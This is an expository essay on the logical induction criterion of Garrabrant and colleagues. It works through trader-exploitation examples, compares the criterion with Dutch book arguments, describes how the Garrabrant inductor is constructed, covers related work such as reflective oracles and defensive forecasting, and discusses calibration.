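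The first example in "Logical Induction" is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader who buys one share every day. After n days he has spent n/2 dollars and holds n shares, so his net worth is n/2 dollars in worlds where 1+1=2 and −n/2 dollars in the others. Suppose the deductive process lists "1+1=2" on day 10. His lowest plausible net worth is then −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 he is ahead in every plausible world, by $5 on that day and by $50 on day 100. The set of his plausible net worths over time has a lower bound but no upper bound, so he exploits the market. If he had instead bought shares in an undecidable sentence at 50 cents, both kinds of world would have stayed plausible, and his possible losses would have grown as fast as his possible gains.

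A trader can also exploit a market without ever buying a sentence that the process proves or refutes. Let φ and ψ be undecidable sentences for which "φ or ψ" is provable, such as an undecidable sentence and its negation. Suppose φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, and a trader buys ten shares of each, for $5 in total. At first there may be a plausible world in which both are false and he has lost the $5. Once the process has listed "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world. His shares are then worth at least $10, a profit of at least $5, even though the process never proves either sentence. If the market keeps offering these prices and he keeps buying, he exploits it.

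A third trader compares the price a of φ with the price b of not-not-φ. His strategy is

(b − a)(φ − a) + (a − b)(not-not-φ − b).

If a is 40 cents and b is 50, he buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of not-not-φ for 5 cents. The two sentences have the same value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel and he keeps one cent. In general he gains (b − a)² dollars a day. If the gap stays at 10 cents, his gains grow without limit.

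If the gap shrinks, this trader may not exploit the market, but one who places larger orders still can. With a gap of 1/n dollars on day n, the first trader's total profit is the sum of 1/n², which never reaches $1.65. A second trader can multiply the day-n order by 2ⁿ without extra risk, because his shares also cancel, and a program needs only about n steps to write down 2ⁿ. The market avoids exploitation by this trader only if the sum of 2ⁿ(b − a)² stays finite, so the gap must close exponentially fast. No comparable speed follows for trades that take time to settle.

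### Why plausible worlds judge the trades

A simpler rule would value a share only when it pays out. An abridged version of the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues describes the share as a note that pays $1 if someone proves φ. Taken literally, this would stop the criterion from governing undecidable sentences properly. The trader who bought φ and ψ would spend $5 a day and never collect anything. A trader who sold a share of an undecidable sentence every day would keep all the money, so the prices of that sentence and its negation would both have to fall to 0. The price would then measure the chance of a proof, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation would no longer sum to 1.

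There are two reasons not to judge trades by what is actually true. The first is philosophical. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020), discussing Hacking's proposal, argues that a person who picks an option that turns out worse has not necessarily been irrational, because she may have had no way of knowing. The second is mathematical and applies to the betting criterion. If φ is true but unprovable, a trader who buys one share a day could never lose, and he would gain without limit unless the price approached $1. The price of every true sentence of arithmetic would therefore have to approach $1, and that of every false one $0. "The price of φ stays above 50 cents from some day on" would then be an arithmetical definition of truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out, so no computable market could satisfy such a criterion.

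At the other extreme, one could drop the deductive process and keep every world that respects "and", "or" and "not". Only propositional logic would then constrain the prices, as in the narrowest reading of the Dutch book argument. The market could charge 50 cents for "1+1=2" forever, since there would always be a world in which the sentence is false and the buyer's share is worthless.

The definition also judges the trader on day n only by what the process has established by then. Suppose a trader buys one theorem a day at 90 cents, and the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 10ⁿ. Every purchase will eventually make 10 cents, but after 100 days only two proofs have arrived. If the rules for "and", "or" and "not" still allow the other 98 theorems to all be false, his lowest plausible net worth is −$88 and keeps falling, so he doesn't exploit the market. A more patient trader can exploit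 it despite the delays, by holding a single share until its proof arrives and only then buying another.

### Limited losses and unlimited gains

If the theory leaves some sentence φ undecided, no market could satisfy the criterion without the lower bound on losses. One trader could buy a share of φ every day while another sells one. After n days, the buyer's net worth in worlds where φ is true is n dollars minus the total of the prices so far. The seller's net worth in worlds where φ is false is that same total. The two figures add up to n dollars, so at least one of them grows without limit whatever prices the market sets. The lower bound disqualifies a trader with unlimited possible gains if its possible losses are unlimited too.

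The requirement that a trader's plausible net worth be bounded below also disqualifies some traders who are making money. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reckless version of the gambler who buys φ at 40 cents and sells it at 60. He trades 10 shares in the first round, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third, and so on. His first two rounds earn $22. In the third, he holds shares that cost $400, so his net worth is −$378 in a plausible world where φ is false. In the fourth, it falls to −$3,778. Each round ends in profit, but his plausible net worth has no lower limit. The market still fails the criterion, because a trader who never holds more than one share of φ can exploit it at limited risk. The bound can be any finite sum and can differ between traders.

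The requirement that gains be unlimited allows the reasoner to learn. Suppose instead that any guaranteed profit counted as exploitation. For each theorem φ, there is a trader that buys one share of φ on day 1 and never trades again. Its program is trivial because it only has to contain φ, and its author need not know that φ is a theorem. The trader profits unless the price of φ on day 1 is already $1. The reasoner would therefore have to price every theorem at $1 from the start, which would again be logical omniscience and is impossible for a computable market.

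Because of this leniency, a market could charge 50 cents for "1+1=2" for a million days, lose half a million dollars to the first trader above, and still satisfy the criterion if it behaved well afterwards. Changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies the criterion, so no finite record of prices can show whether it does.

### The limit on computing time

If traders could compute for as long as they liked, one of them could act like the bookmaker who has already calculated the digit of π. He could bet on one remote digit after another, waiting each time for the deductive process to confirm the result. To be safe from him, the reasoner would have to price the nth digit in the sequence almost correctly by day n, however long the calculation took, so she would again need to know whatever any computation could reveal.

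No computable market can avoid exploitation by a trader with unlimited computing power, because such a trader can calculate the market's future prices. Arithmetic can express a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Before day n, the trader runs the market's program to find that price. If it is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys one share. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Either way the trader gains at least 50 cents, and keeping only one bet open at a time limits its risk. A polynomial-time trader cannot use this strategy if the market's prices take longer than polynomial time to compute.

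Under this clause, a trader's program can still contain any finite number of facts, including theorems that nobody has yet proved, but not an infinite list of answers. To profit forever, a trader needs a pattern it can keep applying within its time limit.

The choice of polynomial time is a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "not crucial to the definition" in their shorter 2017 paper, and they explain in the full paper that they chose it because polynomial-time functions have useful closure properties. For example, a trader who runs two polynomial-time programs one after the other still runs in polynomial time. If traders had only time proportional to n², a market would have fewer strategies to withstand. The resulting inductors could run faster but would miss patterns that take longer to find. A looser limit would have the opposite effect. Some limit is necessary for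 a computable market to exist, but the criterion gives no reason for any particular limit.

### Comparison with the classical Dutch book

Garrabrant and colleagues present the criterion as a weakened form of the rule against Dutch books. The two conditions differ in several respects.

| | Classical Dutch book condition | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets | A bookmaker with unlimited ability | Any trader whose strategies a polynomial-time program can write |
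| What the bettor may know | Every logical truth, on the broad reading | Whatever fits in a finite program or follows from it within the time limit |
| What the bets are | A finite set at fixed odds | One order a day, forever, at changing prices |
| Which cases count | Every logically possible case | On each day, the worlds that are still plausible |
| What counts as winning | A profit in every case, however small | Limited losses in every case and no limit on gains |

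The classical condition is less definite than its entries in the table suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "sure loss" might mean a loss that follows by logic, one that follows by some wider kind of necessity, or one that somebody could foresee, though it is unclear who. It discusses a suggestion to count a loss as sure only if there is a mechanical formula for inflicting it. The 2016 criterion resembles this proposal but also requires that the formula be quick to carry out.

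The criterion is only partly a weakening, because in one respect it is stricter. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book out of finitely many bets against probabilities that obey the axioms. A coherent reasoner can therefore give probability 0 to an undecidable sentence, such as "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", without being open to a Dutch book. But if a market over Peano arithmetic prices this sentence at 0 every day, a trader can take a free share each day with no risk of loss. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute the sentence, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so there will always be a plausible world in which all his shares pay. His net worth in such worlds rises by $1 a day. He therefore exploits the market, even though he is never guaranteed a profit and mathematicians believe his shares are worthless.

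Repeated betting also changes the reasoner's incentives. Critics of the classical argument consider someone who has to post odds on a sentence she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any intermediate probability exposes her to a sure loss, whereas a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she may do better by posting odds that don't reflect her evidence. Over a whole sequence, this advantage disappears. If she always prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 0, a trader can collect free shares, and about one in ten of them pays $1. The criterion doesn't prevent her from guessing on a single sentence on a single day, though.

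Another objection to Dutch book arguments is that a person can refuse to bet. In the 2016 setting she can't, because she is modeled as a dealer who must trade at her posted prices in any quantity. But this is only a way of testing the prices, and most reasoners will never face such a market. Failing the test doesn't by itself show that a reasoner is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues defend the criterion mainly by showing how many other desirable properties follow from it.

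In philosophy, the closest idea to the plausible worlds is Hacking's proposal to judge a person only by the cases that her own knowledge leaves open. Pettigrew develops it with a set of "personally possible" worlds, which are those the person has not yet ruled out. This set shrinks as she learns, much as PC(Dₙ) does. Pettigrew's reasoner rules out worlds by her own thinking, whereas the criterion excludes every world that conflicts with the deductive process's output or with anything that follows from it by the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

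Pettigrew gives the example of a logic student who is working through a truth table for Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", and is not yet certain of it. Pettigrew counts her as rational because a world in which the law fails is still personally possible for her. Under the 2016 criterion, no such world is plausible even on the first day, because the law is true whatever p and q are. The criterion still allows her doubt, because a temporary mistake about one sentence can cost her only a finite amount of money.

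### A standard that names no method

The definition does not specify how to compute a price. It contains no prior probability, no rule for revising beliefs and no instruction about which sentences to consider first. Demski's prior, by contrast, is defined by the procedure that generates it. The 2016 criterion defines a class of markets, and two markets in it may assign very different prices to the same sentence on any given day. The criterion is also not limited to mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic statements could be about the bits in a webcam image, with a deductive process that reports them as they arrive.

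*Logical Induction* proves most of its results for every market that satisfies the criterion, without referring to the specific algorithm it presents. The proofs show that an efficiently computable trader could exploit any market that lacked one of these properties, so every logical inductor has them. The same theorems would apply, without new proofs, to any better algorithm that satisfies the criterion.

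Such theorems would be empty if the class had no members. No computable market can satisfy any of the variations above that judge trades by arithmetical truth, remove the lower bound, count any guaranteed profit or lift the limit on computing time. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that, for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies the original criterion. On each day, that market gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences, so a reasoner could write down all her beliefs.

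## How the Garrabrant inductor is built to satisfy the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing one such market, the Garrabrant inductor, which they call LIA (for "logical induction algorithm"). Its design closely follows the wording of the criterion. The criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, and a program can list all of these traders one after another. If the reasoner could merge them into a single trader and then set prices at which that trader gains almost nothing, no trader on the list could exploit her. Merging them takes some care because some of them would lose money without limit, but finding the prices is harder.

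### Prices that depend on the trades they provoke

To find safe prices, the reasoner needs to know what a trader will order, but the trader's order on any day can depend on that day's prices. Because the trader has to submit a formula rather than a fixed order, the reasoner can calculate what the trader would order at any prices under consideration. This doesn't help if the trader would profit at every price.

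Such a trader would be easy to find if a formula could jump from buying to selling at a particular price. Let χ be the sentence, already used by the trader with unlimited computing power, that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. That trader had to run the market's program to predict the price. Suppose another trader uses a formula that buys one share of χ when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. He only has to read the price, so the limit on computing time doesn't stop him. He gains 51 cents if the price is 49 cents and 50 cents if it is 50, and he makes a profit at every other price too.

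This trader succeeds because his order jumps from buying one share to selling one without passing through zero. Suppose another trader orders 1 − 2p shares of χ at price p. He buys 0.2 shares at 40 cents, sells 0.2 at 60 cents, and orders nothing at 50 cents, so the reasoner can charge 50 cents and lose nothing to him. Even if he bought a full share up to 49.9 cents and sold a full share from 50.1, with his order changing evenly in between, he would still order nothing at some price, because a continuous quantity can't go from positive to negative without being zero somewhere.

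### What the continuity restriction costs

Garrabrant's original picture of a gambler did not require strategies to be continuous; Taylor added that restriction. In the published proof, Garrabrant and colleagues write that they required continuity "for precisely this purpose", so that a fixed-point theorem would supply the prices. The restriction therefore comes from the needs of the algorithm, not from a view about good reasoning. They call the exact list of permitted operations somewhat arbitrary. The formulas only need to be continuous, short enough to write down in polynomial time, and expressive enough to detect many kinds of mispricing.

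One drawback is that a trader can no longer follow a rule like "buy one share if the price is below 40 cents". It has to change the size of its order gradually, for instance by buying a full share up to 39 cents, half a share at 39.5 and none from 40. It is as if the trader had access to the prices only with finite precision. This makes the proofs longer, because Garrabrant and colleagues often sketch an argument using a trader whose orders change abruptly and then have to replace it with a gradual one.

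The restriction also weakens the criterion's guarantee. The reasoner may price sentences like χ slightly below 50 cents on some days and slightly above on others. Each sentence is then true if its price is below 50 cents and false if its price is above. Anyone who could act on which side of 50 cents the price lay would make about 50 cents a bet. The criterion doesn't rule this out, but no computable market could prevent it. For sentences that don't refer to the market, a gradual rule usually earns nearly as much as a sharp one.

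### MarketMaker

The algorithm has three subroutines.

| Subroutine | What it receives for day n | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| MarketMaker | One trader's strategy for day n and all earlier prices | A finite list of prices for day n |
| Budgeter | A budget b, one trader's strategies for days 1 to n, all earlier prices and the deductive process | A scaled-down strategy for day n |
| TradingFirm | All earlier prices and the deductive process | A single strategy for day n that combines many traders |

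MarketMaker handles a single trader. Suppose that his strategy T for day n mentions k sentences. A choice of prices for them is a point V in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and MarketMaker gives every other sentence a price of 0. Let T[φ] be the number of shares of φ that he would order at the prices V. The proof uses the following rule for adjusting the prices:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T[φ])).

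The rule raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything the trader would sell, keeping all prices within the range from 0 to 1. It does this by adding a number of shares to a price, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd, but it serves the purpose.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. If there is only one sentence to price, the graph of the new price against the old starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At an unmoved point, the trader can be buying φ only if its price is already $1, since otherwise his order would push the price up, and he can be selling φ only if its price is already $0. Buying at $1 or selling at $0 can't make a profit, so the trader gains nothing in any world, including worlds that break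 the rules of logic.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. Repeating the adjustment may not work. For the trader who demands 1 − 2p shares, the adjustment changes a price of p to 1 − p, so a price that starts at 40 cents alternates between 60 and 40 forever and never reaches 50.

The exact price may also be irrational, but a market must use rational prices. For example, a trader who demands 1 − 2p² shares at a price of p dollars stops trading only at 1/√2 dollars, or about 70.7 cents. MarketMaker therefore uses rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. At 70 cents, this trader buys 0.02 shares and gains at most 0.6 cents. This is within the limit of about 0.78 cents on day 7, but exceeds the limit of about 0.39 cents on day 8.

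MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force, trying all finite lists of rational prices in a set order. For each list, it calculates the trader's order and the resulting gain under each of the 2ᵏ ways of making the k sentences true or false. It stops at the first list that keeps every gain within the limit. The search always ends because the gains vary continuously with the prices, so any rational prices close enough to the fixed point will meet this condition.

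If the reasoner sets her prices this way every day, the trader's total gain is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $1, so he can't exploit her. This works against any single trader whose formulas a program can compute, however long the program takes.

Often many different prices would work. Suppose a trader orders 1 − p − q shares each of φ and not-φ, where p and q are their prices. It orders nothing whenever the prices add up to $1, so 30 and 70 cents work as well as 90 and 10. Which pair the reasoner picks depends only on the order of its search. This trader makes the reasoner set prices for φ and not-φ that add up to $1, but provides no information about which of them is true.

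### Budgeter

Adding up many traders' orders means that one trader's losses could cancel another's winnings. If these losses had no limit, the combined trader would not count as exploiting the market even if one of its members did. Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars.

For each world W that is plausible on day n, let M be the money he has left in that world, which is b plus the value of all his earlier trades. Let L be the amount that his new order would lose there. Budgeter multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all these worlds, of

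1 / max(1, L/M).

If the trader can afford the loss L in every plausible world, the scaling factor is 1 and the order is unchanged. Otherwise, Budgeter shrinks the order until the trader can just afford the loss in the worst case. Because L depends on prices that the reasoner hasn't set yet, the result is again a formula, which the permitted operations can express.

A trader who is right about a sentence can run out of money before the deductive process proves it. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 buys one share of φ every day at 40 cents, while φ is still false in some plausible world. After two days he could be down 80 cents, with 20 left. His third share could lose 40 cents, so Budgeter halves the order. His original orders could have lost $1.20 by then, which exceeds his budget, so Budgeter blocks every order from this version of the trader from day 4 on, even if a proof of φ arrives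 on day 10.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three facts about Budgeter:

1. If a trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world, Budgeter leaves all his orders unchanged, since he can always afford them.
2. The budgeted trader's plausible net worth never falls below −b, since he can never lose more in a day than he has left.
3. If a trader exploits the market, then so does his budgeted version for some whole number b. Exploitation requires a lower bound on his plausible net worth, and any budget larger than that bound leaves him unaffected.

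### TradingFirm

The next step is to list the efficiently computable traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. The polynomial limits how many steps the program can run on day n. If the program produces a valid strategy within that limit, the trader uses it, and otherwise the trader orders nothing that day. Every pair defines an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears on the list at least once.

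Let Sᵏ be the kth trader on the list with all his orders before day k removed. TradingFirm combines these traders, each with every possible whole-number budget, into one strategy:

TradingFirm = the sum, over all k and b, of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (Sᵏ with budget b).

A program can calculate this sum even though it has infinitely many terms. On day n, only the first n traders are active, and the program can calculate an upper limit on how much any of them could have lost so far. Budgets above that limit have no effect, so the program can combine their terms into one.

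The version with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so together the versions can lose at most the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. The firm's plausible net worth therefore never falls below −$2.

Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. He is on the list, say in position k. Removing his orders before day k changes his net worth by a limited amount, so Sᵏ also exploits the market, and so does Sᵏ with some budget b. Let w be that version's net worth in some plausible world. All the other members together have lost at most $2, so in that world

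firm's net worth ≥ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × w − 2.

Since w has no upper limit, neither does the firm's net worth. The net worth has a lower limit, so the firm exploits the market too.

### The recursion

On each day, LIA runs TradingFirm on its own earlier prices to get the firm's strategy, and then gives this strategy to MarketMaker to get the new prices:

LIAₙ = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

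The proof that these prices satisfy the criterion has two steps. First, if any efficiently computable trader exploited them, the firm would too. Second, MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so the firm does not exploit them, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does. The firm itself need not be efficiently computable, because MarketMaker works against any computable trader.

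An example with two traders shows how the parts interact. The "believer" buys 1 − p shares of φ whenever its price p is below $1, and the "doubter" sells p shares whenever p is above $0. Each has a budget of $1, and for simplicity they have equal weight. The deductive process proves φ on day 3.

| Day | Price of φ | Believer | Doubter | Believer's net worth if φ is true | Doubter's net worth if φ is true |
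|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | Buys half a share | Sells half a share | $0.25 | −$0.25 |
| 2 | 50¢ | Buys half a share | Sells half a share | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 3 | 50¢ | Buys half a share | Sells half a share | $0.75 | −$0.75 |
| 4 | 50¢ | Buys half a share | Sells half a share | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 5 | $1 | Orders nothing | Has no money left | $1.00 | −$1.00 |

Together they demand (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p shares, which is zero when p = 0.5, so MarketMaker sets the price at 50 cents. If the believer had twice the doubter's weight, as the first trader on the list has twice the weight of the second, the price would start at about 67 cents.

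The price does not move on day 3, when the proof arrives, because MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. Only Budgeter does, to determine which losses are still possible. From day 3, the believer's shares pay out in every plausible world, so his budget no longer limits him. The doubter still has 25 cents to lose. Once he has lost it, nobody opposes the believer and the price rises to $1, which is how the reasoner learns that φ is true.

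The full algorithm also includes versions of the doubter with budgets of $2, $3 and so on, each with half the weight of the one before. These keep selling after the first has run out of money, so the price rises in stages from 50 cents to about 67, 80 and 89 cents, and approaches $1 without reaching it. In practice the price would rise sooner, because the list also contains traders that read the deductive process and buy whatever it has just proved.

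The same inequality limits what any trader can win. Since the firm's net worth stays below $1, the net worth of the kth trader with budget b stays below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304 for the tenth trader and a number with more than 300 digits for the thousandth. The criterion is satisfied because the limit is finite for every trader, but a trader far down the list could keep winning money from the reasoner for longer than anyone could wait.

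### Running time and arbitrary choices

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the theory clear and did not try to make the algorithm fast. They note that its running time isn't fully determined, because it depends heavily on how one orders the traders and the rational numbers.

The brute-force search alone makes the algorithm impractical. If the firm traded in just 20 sentences and MarketMaker tried only prices in whole cents, there would be about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices, and checking each one could require calculating gains under about a million combinations of true and false. On later days the firm has more members, they may trade in more sentences, and the prices have to be more precise. One could calculate in advance how fine a grid of prices would be enough, because the operations in a formula limit how steeply it can change. A Python implementation exists, but its author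 wrote it to explain the algorithm to software engineers.

The weights are also largely a matter of choice, since the proof only requires that every weight be positive and that the budgets multiplied by their weights have a finite sum. Someone who expected a certain strategy to do well could put it first on the list to give it far more influence over the early prices, and the resulting market would still be a logical inductor. Choosing the list is therefore similar to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics.

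Even the time limit on traders can be relaxed. According to the online research note *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an inductor that withstands polynomial-time traders becomes one that withstands exponential-time traders if its prices are used only on a rapidly growing sequence of days. On the nth day of the new market, an exponential-time trader takes a number of steps that is exponential in n but only polynomial in the number of days that have passed in the original market.

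*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, an online essay, describes the construction as an "extremely slow" algorithm that runs a prediction market with every polynomial-time trader as a participant. The algorithm's value is in proving that the criterion can be satisfied, however long it takes to run. That was in doubt because the seventeen desiderata turned out to contradict one another, and a betting criterion could easily have had the same fault. But the proof guarantees nothing about the reasoner's prices on any particular day, and no program can calculate in general how long she must wait for a theorem's price to come close to $1.

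### Earlier uses of the same device

Each part of the construction was fairly standard, which helps explain how Garrabrant and Taylor found a first version within a day. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* names one source, reflective oracles, which Taylor had helped develop. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies programs that predict each other, such as two players in a game who have each read the other's source code. If each tries to run the other's program, neither finishes.

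A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves query the oracle. If the question is whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is higher than p and no when it is lower. When the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. A definite yes would make it output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

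This is the same puzzle as χ, and the solution is again a balance at one half. Random answers make the balance possible in Fallenstein and colleagues' version, whereas a logical inductor relies on the traders' orders changing gradually. To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues used an infinite-dimensional form of Shizuo Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points.

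Another research note, *Bounded Oracle Induction*, points out that someone might have derived logical induction from reflective oracles in the first place, because Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's. The note describes a market built that way. The reasoner draws a random trader and a random budget, asks the trader for a claim about the world, and conditions her probabilities on that claim. If the trader has taken too long or may have overspent, she leaves her probabilities unchanged. An oracle with a time limit ensures that her final probabilities match her initial ones. No efficient trader of the kind defined in the note can exploit this market, but whether the market has all the properties of a logical inductor depends on a conjecture that the note leaves open.

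*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct strategies that approach an equilibrium even when the players don't know what game they are in. These strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to them but may have no way to compute how close it is. The Garrabrant inductor avoids this difficulty because MarketMaker prices only finitely many sentences each day and can check that its approximation is good enough.

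Defensive forecasting is an even closer match. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies a game between a forecaster and a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. In each round, the sceptic announces a continuous function S, the forecaster announces a probability p, and then the outcome y, which is 0 or 1, becomes known. The sceptic's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p), the value of buying S(p) shares at price p. If S is zero anywhere, the forecaster chooses a p where it is zero. If S is always positive, she forecasts 1, and if it is always negative, she forecasts 0. In each case the sceptic gains nothing. MarketMaker aims for exactly this when it prices only one sentence, and that case needs no fixed-point theorem.

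Vovk and colleagues discuss a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, another form of χ, in which the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Their forecasts converge to 0.5, and an observer who can measure them only with finite precision cannot detect anything wrong. They mention randomising the forecasts as an alternative to requiring continuity. They also conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory corresponds to a continuous betting strategy. If they are right, requiring continuity loses little, at least in classical probability.

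In a later version of the game, from *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), the sceptic starts with one unit of capital and may never risk going below zero, and the forecaster wins if the sceptic's capital stays bounded. This resembles the logical induction criterion, which defines exploitation by the same combination of limited losses and unlimited gains. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem to forecasts of many quantities at once, which is closer to the problem that MarketMaker solves. The idea may be older, as *Predictions as statements and decisions* obtains similar forecasts from a lemma by Levin about tests of randomness.

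A commenter on an online post about logical induction suggested that defensive forecasting deserved mention as a historical precursor. Garrabrant's history does not mention it, so there is no sign there that it influenced the discovery. In defensive forecasting, each outcome becomes known immediately after the forecast, so the sceptic's wealth is always known, whereas a mathematical sentence may stay unsettled forever, so Garrabrant and colleagues needed plausible worlds to value a trader's shares.

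Defensive forecasting also shows that how informative the forecasts are depends on which bettors the forecaster has to withstand. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, consider a forecaster whose only aim is for her average forecast to match the average outcome. The resulting algorithm repeats the previous outcome. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, it is wrong every time after the first or second round, but the difference between the two averages still shrinks to zero. Vovk and colleagues had already noticed that when the sceptic's bets don't depend on the current forecast, the forecaster can defeat him by always announcing 0 or 1. A logical inductor's prices are more informative because it has to withstand every efficient continuous trader, including those that react to its current prices.

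In the simple setting, the method is practical. Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. On 1,000 random bits, their forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which is based on the proportion of ones so far. The forecasts then fell fairly quickly over 1,000 zeros. Over the next 1,000 bits, all ones, they started to rise but slowed around 0.5.

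Perdomo and Recht argue that stating clearly how forecasts will be judged can lead directly to an algorithm, and the algorithms in their survey are fast. For forecasts tested against d features of the data, each prediction takes time roughly proportional to d, and the average error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The Garrabrant inductor has no comparable guarantee. Repeated halving can find a single price because the sign of the sceptic's order shows which half of the interval to keep. But MarketMaker must find many prices at once, and each order depends on all of them, so an order's sign no longer shows which half to keep.

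## Calibration and sequences that look random

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence is a theorem, a logical inductor's price for the nth one is close to $1 by day n, for all large enough n, even if its proof takes far longer to find. But most sequences mix true and false sentences, and there may be no efficient way to tell them apart. A reasoner who can't do so should at least give probabilities that match how often such sentences are true.

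The usual measure of this is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, notes that many people treat this as a minimal requirement for a good forecaster, and that experienced weather forecasters mostly meet it. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure it with a score:

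score = the sum, over every probability p she uses, of (share of her forecasts equal to p) × (frequency of true outcomes among them − p)².

She is well calibrated if the score tends to 0 as her forecasts accumulate.

### A good reasoner with a bad record

A reasoner can give the right probabilities and still score badly on calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sequence of sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to "the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is too large to write out. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, the right probability for each sentence is 50%, at least until someone has had time to calculate the digit.

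The table shows what could happen if the reasoner gives 50% every time.

| Cluster | Sentences | Suppose they are all | True sentences so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | False | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100 | True | 91.0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | True | 99.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | False | 9.9% |
| 6 | 100,000 | False | 1.0% |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | True | 90.1% |

Each cluster contains more than nine times as many sentences as all the earlier ones combined, so at the end of every cluster the frequency of truth is above 90% or below 10%. The reasoner's score therefore never converges. After the fourth cluster it is (0.991 − 0.5)², or about 0.24, close to 0.25, the worst possible score for someone who always answers 50%.

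One could try to correct for the clusters by asking for the probability of each sentence given the truth values of all the earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because a reasoner usually needs the unconditional probability of a sentence. To recover it for the nth sentence, she would have to combine conditional probabilities for 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of earlier truth values, and the many small errors would make the answer useless.

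### Recurring calibration

The logical induction criterion does imply a weaker property, recurring calibration. It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, meaning sentences the theory either proves or refutes. To check prices around 80 cents, for example, we can give each sentence a weight that depends on its price. The weight is 0 up to 78 cents, rises evenly to 1 at 79, stays there until 81 and falls evenly to 0 at 82. If the weights add up to infinity, the weighted frequency of true sentences has a limit point between 78% and 82%.

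A limit point of a sequence is a value to which it comes arbitrarily close infinitely often. If the frequency converges, its limit is its only limit point, so the reasoner is well calibrated in the ordinary sense. If it doesn't, she is only guaranteed to look well calibrated from time to time. In the cluster example, the theorem guarantees only that 50% is a limit point, and the frequency passes through 50% whenever a false cluster follows a true one or the reverse.

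The weights must be gradual because of sentences like χ, each of which is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A sharp boundary at 50 cents would put all the true ones in one group and all the false ones in the other, so no market that keeps their prices near 50 cents could be calibrated on both groups.

### From calibration to unbiasedness

Calibration is also a weak property, even when it holds. Suppose the reasoner assigns 80% probability to 100 sentences, of which only 60 are true. If she also assigns 80% to another 100 sentences that she knows are true, her record becomes 160 out of 200, or 80%. She is now perfectly calibrated, but only because she understated her confidence in the second group.

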